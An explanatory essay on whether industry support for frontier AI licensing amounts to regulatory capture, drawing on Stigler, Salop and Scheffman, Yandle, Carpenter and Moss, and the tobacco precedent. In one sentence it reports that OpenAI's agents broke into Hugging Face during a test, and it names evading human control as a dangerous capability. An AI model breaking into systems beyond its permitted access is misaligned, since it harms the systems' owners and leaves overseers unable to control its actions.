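# Regulation Backed by Dominant Firms in Tobacco, Banking and Pharmaceuticals, and What It Implies for Frontier AI Licensing

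## What regulatory capture means and what a frontier AI licence would require

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, by its own action, turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Suppose a city sets up a commission to protect taxi passengers. Cab owners come to every hearing but passengers never do, and after a few years the owners persuade the commissioners to stop issuing permits for new cabs. Passengers wait longer and pay more, while the existing permits rise in value. A rule that favours some firms by accident is not capture, and neither is a rule that serves everyone, even if the industry asked for it.

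Since 2023, the term "regulatory capture" has come up often in arguments about licensing frontier AI models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. This is partly because some of the people who proposed a licence worked for companies that would need one.

An *incumbent* is a firm already established in a market, and in this dispute usually one of the largest, as Google is in web search. An *entry barrier* is a cost or requirement that new firms must meet before they can compete, such as the safety certificate a new airline needs before it can carry passengers. *Premarket approval* is a requirement that a regulator authorise a product before anyone sells it, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must do for new prescription drugs.

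Legislators often soften a new rule for some firms. *Grandfathering* exempts products or firms that were on the market before a set date, as when a city requires sprinklers in new apartment blocks but not existing ones. This tends to help incumbents, since a newcomer has no old products to exempt. A *size threshold* is a level of assets, revenue or computing power below which a rule does not apply, and it usually helps small firms. New York's RAISE Act, a state AI safety law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

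### Why the same rule weighs more on a small firm

The cost of obeying a rule is a fixed compliance cost if it does not grow in proportion to a firm's size. A rule might cost every firm $2 million a year for a few lawyers, a testing team and an outside auditor. That is 10% of revenue for a firm with revenue of $20 million, and 0.01% for a firm with revenue of $20 billion. If the smaller firm normally keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, the rule would eliminate that profit, while the cost to the larger firm would be negligible.

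A charge of 1% of revenue, by contrast, would take $200,000 from one firm and $200 million from the other, giving neither an advantage. Most real rules fall somewhere in between, because a large firm has more products to test and more staff to train. But the gap in cost relative to revenue is hard to close. Even if the larger firm had to spend fifty times as much as the smaller one, or $100 million, that would be only 0.5% of its revenue.

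Exempting small firms changes this calculation. If the $2 million rule exempted every firm with revenue below $500 million, the small firm would pay nothing and the smallest firm still covered would pay about 0.4% of its revenue.

The percentages are the same whether the large firm lobbied for the rule, fought it or ignored it, although a firm that has calculated them may decide to accept a cost that hurts its rivals more.

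### The two proposals of 2023

Testifying before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to create a federal agency to license and audit AI models. Two years later he was telling senators that regulation must not slow the industry down (Fortune, 2025). In answer to a question from Senator John Kennedy at the 2023 hearing, he said the agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. Safety standards would include tests for dangerous capabilities, and independent experts would audit compliance.

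Four senators, the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham, supported the idea of a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* treated the licensing regime as the centrepiece of the testimony and judged the proposal unready.

The second proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), was much more detailed. It set out several ways to regulate the most capable models, with licensing at the strict end. Of the 24 listed authors, four gave an affiliation with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind and one with Microsoft; most of the others came from universities and policy institutes. According to a note on the first page, being listed does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by any author's employer.

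They supported licensing only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They worried that licensing the systems of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger, and described licensing as a tool to have ready in case it is needed.

### What the applicant would face

**Who must apply.** The duty would fall on developers of frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues define these as highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Examples of such capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. The word "could" brings in models before anyone has shown that they are dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues concede that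 their definition is not precise enough for a statute. As a first approximation, they suggest looking at models whose training uses more than some very large amount of computing power.

The threshold for needing a licence determines which rivals must get one, so its drafting matters for capture. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, examined the best-known attempt to set a threshold, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill did not require licences, but it set a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training. Legislators later added a minimum computing cost of $100 million because critics expected cheaper computing to bring more and more developers under the bill. The threshold could also miss important models such as OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many larger models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly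 have fallen below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the threshold on the company instead, for instance on its yearly spending on AI research, which would spare small developers more reliably.

A government could require the licence before wide release, before training, or both. A release licence resembles drug approval. The argument for requiring a licence earlier is that thieves can steal a model before its release, and that developers use models internally and test them on small groups well before the public sees them. A training licence would also let the regulator see earlier what is coming. There is a precedent in aviation, where US builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they can test them.

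**What the applicant must show.** For a release licence, the developer would demonstrate that it meets a set of safety standards. Anderljung and colleagues suggest what these might contain:

- an assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities, and of how reliably it does what its developers and users intend;
- scrutiny by outside experts with enough access and time to do the job;
- release conditions that follow from the assessed risk, from no extra restrictions up to no release at all;
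- continued monitoring, with a fresh assessment when new information appears.

To get a training licence, a developer might have to show that it can protect the model from theft, keeps a register of safety incidents, and assessed the risks before starting the training run.

A government body could refuse a licence or later revoke one it had granted. Altman wanted a new agency to do this. Anderljung and colleagues took no position on which agency should have the power, which leaves a large gap because their main worry about capture concerns the regulator's staff. Officials who know much less than the companies tend to accept the companies' account of what is safe. The paper suggests waiting periods before officials can move between the regulator and the industry, independent expertise, and a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking. It also suggests subsidies to limit compliance costs for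 smaller organisations, and acknowledges that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator is expert.

The proposal acknowledges the risk of regulatory capture, but critics think safeguards cannot remove it. They argue that the leading laboratories can afford the tests, lawyers and delays that a licence would bring, while smaller rivals and newcomers cannot. On this view, when the leading laboratories ask for licensing, they are asking the government to protect their position, whatever they say about safety.

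### Registration, transparency and audits

A licence differs from lighter duties on AI developers in what happens if the government does nothing. A developer that needs a licence has to wait for approval before releasing its model, whereas under lighter duties it can release the model without a response.

Registration only identifies the developer to the authorities. New York has opened a portal through which large frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027. Transparency duties require disclosure, and The Paypers describes two versions. New York will require firms to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires published frameworks but allows 15 days for an incident report. An audit has an outsider check whether the firm meets its obligations. Illinois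 will require annual audits from 2028, according to Tam's survey of the state laws, *United States*.

All of these carry fixed costs, so the arithmetic above applies to them as well. But none of them can keep a competitor out of the market entirely while an official decides.

A power to suspend a model is closer to a licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop training, releasing or internally using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it would cover only systems that cost more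 than $100 million in computing to train, and that systems an operator offers to others must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Both bills require the government to justify stopping a model, whereas a licence would require the developer to provide evidence before starting.

### Whether any government requires a licence now

As of early December 2026, the United States has no formal licensing requirement for frontier AI. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in the section on this arrangement authorises mandatory licensing. Congressional Research Service's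 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing. The accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September is voluntary too, and Congress has not agreed on what a law should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

The answer is less clear in practice. In June the government used export controls against Anthropic, which had to halt access to two of its models on 12 June and restored it on 1 July (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a critical commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that a White House official has since said the administration would probably do the same to a company that does not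 cooperate. Conner (2026) calls the review framework a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, and pointed out in October that the administration had not published it.

"De facto licence" seems to me too strong on this evidence.

Suspending a model after the fact is different from requiring a permit beforehand, and nobody has shown that the government held back a model because its developer skipped the review. Still, a company that expects export controls if it declines the review has little choice, and a newcomer cannot prepare for terms it is not allowed to read.

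The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, assess risks and report serious incidents, but they do not need a permit to release their models. China's 2023 rules on generative AI are closer to a licence, since many public services must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. These requirements depend on a service's influence on the public and have little to do with whether its model is at the frontier.

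Demand for a real licence persists, and it no longer comes mainly from laboratories. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece from October, calls for delaying Anthropic's and OpenAI's share sales until Congress creates such a licence. Critics who warn of regulatory capture answer such calls with precedents from three older industries, but large firms did not support the law in every case. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, lobbied for the 2009 law that gave the FDA authority over tobacco products. Large banks mostly fought the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 overhaul of financial regulation that followed the 2008 crisis, although critics say small banks bore the heavier burden. Drug makers fought the 1962 law that required them to prove to the FDA that a new medicine works before they could sell it.

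## The case that large firms back rules to burden smaller rivals

Critics of AI licensing took their argument from American economists who, in the 1970s and early 1980s, tried to explain why so many regulated industries seemed content with their regulators.

### Why an industry wants control of entry

The case starts with *The theory of economic regulation*, in which Stigler (1971) proposed that an industry usually acquires its regulation, much as it might buy a service, and that regulators then run the rules mainly for the industry's benefit. He allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, which plainly hurt the firms that sell them.

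Stigler listed four things an industry might want from government's power to compel people, which private firms lack: a cash subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitutes (butter producers would like to see margarine suppressed), and prices fixed by law. He thought cash was often the worst of these, because a subsidy attracts new firms until they have divided it up, while a limit on entry keeps the gain with existing firms. His example was the oil import quotas of the time, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. He estimated that the oil industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash if it had not had to share the money with every newcomer to refining.

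Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control of entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and that the number of licensed trucking companies kept falling even though truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for new federal certificates. Occupational licences are among the strongest barriers to entry, since working without one is a crime.

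A democracy can tolerate such rules because they cost each voter little and bring each company a large gain. The oil quotas cost Americans $5 billion, or about $25 each for the 1971 population, which is too little for most people to write to Congress about. If a hundred companies had shared the $2.5 billion, each would have gained $25 million a year, enough to pay for lobbyists, campaign donations and public persuasion. Voters choose a representative every few years on all issues at once, and few would change their vote over $25. A representative who turned down ten large industries would face ten well-funded efforts to elect someone friendlier.

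The argument seems to fit frontier AI rather well. There are few leading laboratories, and Stigler conjectured that a concentrated industry can put more resources into a campaign for legislation. The people with the most to lose from a licensing requirement include future founders, whose companies do not yet exist to lobby against it.

But Stigler was writing about an industry gaining at the public's expense, and his evidence suggests that regulation tends to favor small firms over large ones. He argued that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so they usually get more than their share. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8%. The critics therefore need a second theory to get from "industries seek protection" to "large AI companies want rules that hurt small ones".

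### Raising rivals' costs

The case draws on *Raising Rivals' Costs*, a short paper that the economists Salop and Scheffman (1983) wrote for the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency. They were looking for ways a dominant firm could harm competitors without predatory pricing, which means selling at a loss until rivals give up. Predatory pricing is expensive for the predator, which loses money on more sales than its smaller victim does and may never recover the loss.

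Unlike predatory pricing, raising rivals' costs can be profitable at once, even if no rival leaves the market, because rivals with higher costs produce less and the price goes up. It also doesn't require a large cash reserve, and the dominant firm may be able to make the change irreversible, which makes the threat more credible. Salop and Scheffman named government regulation as one method, and noted that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

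A dominant firm may even accept higher costs for itself if its rivals' costs rise more. According to one analysis of the *Pennington* case, a dispute over wages in coal mining, an industry-wide wage agreement raised every mine's costs but hurt small mines more because they relied more on labour than the large mechanised ones.

Their condition for such a strategy to pay is that the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the leader's own average cost. Suppose the leader sells 100 units at a price of 10, and each unit costs 8 to make. A new rule adds 0.30 to its unit cost and 1.00 to its rivals'. The rivals cut back, and the price rises by 0.80. The leader earns 0.50 more on every unit, so its profit rises by 50 if its volume is unchanged.

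| | Before the rule | After, selling 100 | After, selling 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 10.00 | 10.80 | 10.80 |
| Leader's unit cost | 8.00 | 8.30 | 8.30 |
| Profit per unit | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Total profit | 200 | 250 | 187.50 |

The last column shows how a fall in volume can undo the gain. If the higher price cuts the leader's sales to 75 units, the leader ends up 12.50 worse off than before the rule. It breaks even at 80. A leader with higher margins can lose fewer sales before the gain disappears. If each unit had cost 2 to make rather than 8, a 6% fall would have been enough. This is why Salop and Scheffman stated their condition at the leader's original output, counting only the price rise the leader can charge while still selling its 100 units.

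How large that price rise will be depends mostly on the customers. From Salop and Scheffman's equations it follows that, with the leader's output held constant,

price rise = rivals' cost increase × 1 / (1 + *e* / ((1 − *s*) × *f*))

where *e* is the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%), *f* is the equivalent figure for the rivals' supply, and *s* is the leader's market share. Give the leader half the market and set *f* at 2. If customers are reluctant to give up the product, with *e* at 0.25, the price rises by the 0.80 in the example. If they leave easily, with *e* at 4, it rises by only 0.20. The leader's own cost has gone up by 0.30, so it loses money on a rule that costs its rivals more than three times as much per unit.

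Much of the cost of an AI licence, however, would be fixed. A fixed cost does not make the next unit more expensive to produce, so a rival that stays in the market has little reason to raise its price. The leader benefits only if the cost makes some rivals leave or keeps others from entering. Salop and Scheffman allowed for both, but the leader's gain is then slower and less certain than in the example.

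### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company can hardly ask Congress in public to raise its competitors' costs, so it needs a more acceptable reason for the rule, preferably offered by someone else.

As a government economist in the late 1970s, Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations, many of them very expensive for the benefit they promised. He assumed that the regulators needed to learn economics, but many regulators turned out to know a good deal of it. He was more surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules, and sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of them.

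The explanation in Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) is named for two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they believe drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors are shut for the day. The two groups need not meet or like each other. The Baptists supply a moral argument that politicians can repeat in public, and the bootleggers supply resources.

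Sixteen years later, Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that Baptists care about the principle of a law and bootleggers about its details. Bootleggers would never back a ban on Sunday drinking, as opposed to Sunday sales, because they want fewer competitors but as many drinkers as possible. He therefore advised looking in the details for three signs of a coalition, which are grandfather clauses, stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, and rules that prescribe a technology instead of setting a target.

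His favourite example was a provision of the 1977 Clean Air Act that required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers, which clean exhaust gas, even if it burned cleaner coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the rule. So did interests tied to high-sulphur eastern coal, because it removed much of the advantage of cleaner western coal. He also thought that consumer groups who press the FDA to be cautious help drug companies whose products are already approved.

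Yandle's story about the northern spotted owl is the closest example of the arithmetic above. In the early 1990s, court decisions and federal rules to protect the bird closed more than five million acres of public forest to loggers. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but timber prices rose sharply, and its profit in the first quarter of 1992 was 81% higher than a year earlier. The company had also hired biologists to look for owl habitat on land it did not own.

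### How the critics apply this to AI

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in technology start-ups, applied Yandle's theory to the AI debate in June 2023, three weeks after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. In an essay on the a16z website, he called the alarm about AI a moral panic. In his account, the Baptists were people who sincerely believed that AI might destroy society, and the bootleggers were those who stood to make money from the restrictions. "The problem with the Bootleggers is that they win," he wrote (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). He argued that the bootleggers would get regulatory capture and a cartel, and the Baptists would be left wondering what had gone wrong.

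Andreessen wanted large companies and start-ups to build AI as fast as they could, with no government-protected cartel and no barriers to open-source AI, according to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the comparison with Prohibition on a podcast in July.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, argued that the intended target was open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download, run and modify. He told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore stoking fear of human extinction (quoted in LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*). At a World Economic Forum meeting that year, he said he had not expected to spend so much of 2023 trying to persuade governments not to outlaw open-source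 software (World Economic Forum, 2023, transcript). Ng would regulate applications, such as a medical device that contains an AI model, but not the general-purpose model itself.

Licensing may raise costs most for open-source developers. They often give their models away, so they have no sales over which to spread the cost of a licence, and they cannot monitor how people use a model after downloading it. Some also trained their models cheaply. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* cites a model that took 384 Nvidia chips 60 days to train. At the hourly cloud prices given there, training cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so a $2 million compliance programme would roughly double or triple the developer's costs. However, a licence required only for models that cost more than $100 million to train would not affect such a developer.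 The essay's other objection is that licensed companies could dismiss outside critics as uninformed, which a cost threshold would not prevent. It recommends that a varied group of academics, companies and charities build and evaluate the most advanced models.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has published the fullest attempt to combine the three theories. It treats safety advocates as sincere and explains the companies' motive by market conditions. Leadership in AI has shifted among five or six firms, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. This pressure gives firms a reason to ask the state for protection. They also know far more about their models than lawmakers do, which helps them influence the definitions that determine who must comply.

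According to the same analysis, however, some companies may only be trying to prevent something worse. Competition also weakens the charge somewhat, because a company that leads this year may be a struggling rival by the time the licensing agency opens.

A commentary on the R Street Institute website credits Adam Thierer, a fellow there, with observing that AI incumbents often write the regulation themselves. Lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the firms they mean to regulate, and the resulting rules protect those firms. Thierer has long argued for "permissionless innovation", under which people may try out a new technology without asking first, whereas a licence requires them to ask. The institute's longer analysis favours private arrangements in which insurers and standards bodies compete to vouch for a model's safety.

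On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was harming start-ups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Sacks wanted preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same matter. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the accusation, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

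Sacks's charge fits the economics less well than the charges of 2023 did. He was complaining about state laws. The most prominent of them that autumn, California's SB 53, puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If a rule adds 0.30 to the leader's unit cost and nothing to its rivals', the rivals have no reason to cut back, so the price stays the same and the leader is worse off. Sacks's best answer is that a start-up exempt in one state may still face many other state laws with different definitions, and has to plan for the day it outgrows the exemption.

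Ball (2025), a critic of a central AI regulator, accepts in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that capture is likely where officials know much less than the firms, and that it can happen without corruption, through ordinary contact and deference. But he finds that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He worries more about other groups with something to lose from AI, such as lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies. A single agency with power over the most capable models would give them one place to press for restrictions. They might ask, for example, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's own work.

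Ball's alternative is a voluntary scheme in which the government authorises several private bodies to certify developers. A developer that joins and meets the standard gets protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models. The bodies would compete for developers, who could also choose not to join. Developers might choose the most lenient certifier, so Ball includes safeguards meant to prevent that.

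### A possible motive and an actual one

The main objection to this argument is that the theory shows how a company could gain from a rule, but not that the company sought the rule for that reason or that its efforts shaped the law.

When Stigler tested his theory on occupational licensing, more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he claimed only a "modicum" of additional support from comparing occupations. His theory also implies that licensing comes later where customers are organised enough to resist it, as livestock farmers were with veterinarians. Many buyers of frontier AI are large businesses, which would have the money and a reason to fight a licence that raised the prices they pay.

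The stronger versions of capture theory also fit the historical record poorly. ProMarket, the publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, points out that within about fifteen years of Stigler's article, governments dismantled much of the entry and price control he described, in trucking and airlines among other industries. Another essay there finds the cases in which industry opposed new regulation "too numerous to ignore" (ProMarket (2021)). It argues that capture theory is most useful for explaining what happens after a regulator exists, when the industry can be sure of a hearing and everyone else has to organise to get one. Such unequal access would still be a serious concern about an AI licensing agency, even if every laboratory had fought the agency's creation.

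Yandle's theory has the opposite weakness because it fits too easily. He wrote that once one understands it, bootleggers and Baptists seem to be everywhere. Nearly every safety rule helps some firm and has sincere supporters, so an observer learns very little from finding both. The same reasoning would apply to critics such as Andreessen and Sacks. They come from venture capital, which gains when start-ups face fewer rules, but that does not prove they are wrong or insincere.

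Yandle's advice about details is more useful here because it suggests what evidence to look for. A laboratory that wanted licensing to burden smaller rivals would be expected to resist exemptions for them and prefer standards that only its own methods can meet. The 2023 licensing proposal by Anderljung and colleagues, some of them from OpenAI, did neither, and even suggested subsidies for smaller organisations. This is only weak evidence against that motive, because a suggestion in a paper does not commit a company to anything. The provisions the laboratories pressed for once legislators began drafting bills are much better evidence.

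## The case that industry support does not prove capture

A company can ask for a rule and benefit from it without being a major reason the rule exists. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, compare careless accusations of capture to convicting a son of murdering his father because neighbours heard them quarrel a few days before the death. The quarrel is a good reason to question the son, but it doesn't prove his guilt.

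### What an accuser has to show

Carpenter and Moss, who both teach at Harvard, speak of capture only if the industry intended the result as well as acting to bring it about. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to establish:

- what the public interest is in the case at hand, stated so that someone could show it to be wrong;
- that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
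- that the industry meant this to happen, and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

In the taxi example, the public interest might be short waits and low fares. The commission moved away from it when it stopped issuing permits, and the cab owners caused this by lobbying at every hearing. If the commission had stopped because the mayor wanted less traffic, the owners would have gained just as much without having captured the commission.

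Some famous evidence of capture falls short of this standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things" as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter for decades, but it is only one man's prediction.

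The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a federal limit on cotton dust once they had complied with it. He presumed that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing American law could also explain why the firms stopped asking.

Radio is a harder case for sceptics of regulation. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter find essentially no evidence for the common claim among historians that established broadcasters were to blame for the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more of the spectrum to stations. They say every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, wanted the same decision.

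Critics cannot yet show that frontier AI laboratories have captured licensing policy, because no American law requires a licence. At most, they can say that the laboratories are attempting capture. They can fairly reply that waiting for proof means waiting until the barrier to entry is in place. Carpenter and Moss wrote their standard mainly for scholars, and they accept that citizens and policymakers will almost always have to decide on inconclusive data.

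### Strong and weak capture

Even proven capture is not always a reason to abolish a rule. Carpenter and Moss call capture *strong* if the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new regime, and *weak* if industry influence has made a rule worse but the rule still benefits the public on balance.

Suppose a rule brings benefits worth $100 million a year and costs $60 million, a net gain of $40 million. If lobbying reduces that gain by $25 million, the public is still $15 million better off, and the capture is weak. If lobbying reduces it by $55 million, the public loses $15 million a year, and the capture is strong. Weak capture is a reason to repair the rule, while strong capture is a reason to repeal or replace it. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is quite rare, based mostly on studies of American agencies.

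The distinction depends on what the public gets, regardless of the regulator's loyalties. Even a licensing law that the laboratories' lobbyists drafted could therefore count as weakly captured if it prevented enough harm. The dispute over capture thus depends heavily on the dispute over danger. Someone who thinks an unlicensed model could help to kill a million people will see almost any capture of a working licence as weak, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will see no benefit to set against the costs.

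### Other reasons to back a rule

A firm that expects regulation anyway may prefer to help write it. Philip Morris said it supported FDA authority over tobacco because the law would remove uncertainty (Higgins, 2009, *Regulating Tobacco May Benefit Cigarette Giant Philip Morris*). When a draft federal AI bill by Anthropic leaked in October 2026, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said policymakers had wanted to see its ideas in legislative form.

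A company that helps write a rule can also soften it. Anthropic's draft bill would have let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model, but the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, wants the government to be able to block first and argue later. He thought Anthropic appeared to be putting its business interests first.

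A firm may also want its competitors to meet a standard that it already meets. If one laboratory spends $50 million testing a model and a rival skips the tests, a rule that makes both of them test removes the rival's cost advantage. Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, told Higgins that the tobacco bill would hold every manufacturer to "the same high standards". In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei favoured regulating all US frontier companies because that "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

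A rule requiring tests that the leading firm has already paid for raises its rivals' costs, whether or not the tests benefit the public. If the tests prevent accidents, the rivals were saving money at the public's expense and have lost nothing they were entitled to. If the tests merely copy the leader's habits, the rule is the kind of product standard that Salop and Scheffman warned about.

The last innocent reason for a firm to support licensing is that it wants the public to trust its products. A hospital that wants to use an AI model cannot inspect it thoroughly, and the developer's assurances are weak evidence because every developer gives them. Approval from a regulator that sometimes rejects models is better evidence, and the developer cannot provide it alone. But a firm can also want the appearance of supervision without the substance. Olney liked the railway commission partly because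 it satisfied the public's demand for supervision that was in fact "almost entirely nominal". So wanting public trust is an innocent reason only if the regulator has real power to refuse approval.

Even Sacks, who accuses the laboratories of capture, argued in a September 2026 post that OpenAI and Anthropic had good business reasons to trade some of their models' power for reliability (reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). Customers punish unpredictable models, he argued, and a damaging cyberattack could expose a developer to enormous lawsuits. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. A company with these motives might well support safety standards even if it had no rivals.

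### The health groups beside Philip Morris

In 2007, 63 national health organisations and more than 300 state and local ones also backed the tobacco bill that Philip Morris supported, according to *FDA legislation* by Matthew Myers, who led the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Myers argued that health groups should judge the bill by whether it would save lives, regardless of which tobacco companies supported it.

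Myers also answered the suspicion that Philip Morris had shaped the bill. The company had supported earlier bills in 2001, which the same health leaders had opposed because of their loopholes. The later bill closed those loopholes and was stronger than one that the whole public-health community had backed in 1998. If he was right, the health groups kept their position while the text moved towards the public interest and Philip Morris, the largest company, came to support it. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that the text had moved towards the company's interests instead.

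Myers's other argument is much weaker. Every other tobacco company opposed the bill, and he took this as a sign that most of the industry thought it bad for business. But rivals would also oppose a rule that burdened them more than the market leader, so their opposition fits the critics' theory at least as well as his.

After the bill became law in 2009, Myers denied that the burden on a company depended on its size, saying that only irresponsible companies would face much higher costs. His colleague Vince Willmore conceded to Higgins that the bill could strengthen Philip Morris, but said that shrinking the total market mattered more than any company's share of it.

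Willmore's position is coherent. Suppose the leader sells 50 of every 100 packs, and a new law cuts total sales to 70 while raising the leader's share to 60%. The leader now sells 42 packs and its rivals 28, down from 50. People smoke less, but the leader is more dominant and may also make more money, if its profit per pack rises by more than 19%. A health group can reasonably accept that result even though a small manufacturer has no reason to.

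AI developers cannot use this defence as it stands. The health groups wanted people to buy fewer cigarettes from every company, so the loss of a competitor did not trouble them. Most supporters of AI licensing want people to have useful models at a good price, so for them the loss of competition is a real drawback.

### Replies from AI writers and the laboratories

Not all writers who worry about capture in AI conclude that governments should leave the technology alone. Thomas Metcalf's 2025 paper, whose abstract appears in Longterm Wiki's *AI safety and regulatory capture*, finds an "enormous potential" for capture in AI safety and sets out the injustices it could cause. This puts him closer to the critics than to the laboratories, but he asks for caution and reviews proposals for reducing the problem, which suggests he does not think the risk rules out regulation.

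*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, argues that AI is especially exposed to regulatory capture because the technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. It adds that Stigler's theory does not imply that all regulation is useless or harmful.

In Anthropic's reply to Sacks, Amodei said the company had supported the exemption for smaller companies in California's SB 53 and had proposed an early version of it. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them "makes no sense for us".

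Yandle advises looking at the details, and by that test the exemption counts in Anthropic's favour. The point about customers is weaker, because start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models are its customers, but a start-up that trains its own frontier model is a competitor. The exemption would also not protect a large rival such as Meta, whose revenue is far above $500 million. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose from a federal approval process, because of its open models.

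Sacks proposed a test of sincerity. If OpenAI and Anthropic really fear their unreleased models, he wrote, they can slow down without anyone's permission, and if they refuse, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". A refusal would be weaker evidence than he claims, because a laboratory may sincerely believe both that everyone should slow down and that slowing down alone would only hand its lead to someone less careful. Sacks answers that the two companies are so far ahead that they need not worry about anyone else, but each would still have the other to worry about.

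An agreement between them could solve this, but competitors who agree to limit output risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei therefore wants the government to mediate, or at least enable, the discussions. Townhall treats this as the strongest evidence for Sacks's case, but an honest safety agreement would need the same protection from antitrust law as a cartel, so Amodei's position is poor evidence either way.

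### Whether it matters who profits

Defenders of the laboratories sometimes say that a claim is true or false regardless of who profits from it. This is logically correct. For example, whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon does not depend on its developer's share price.

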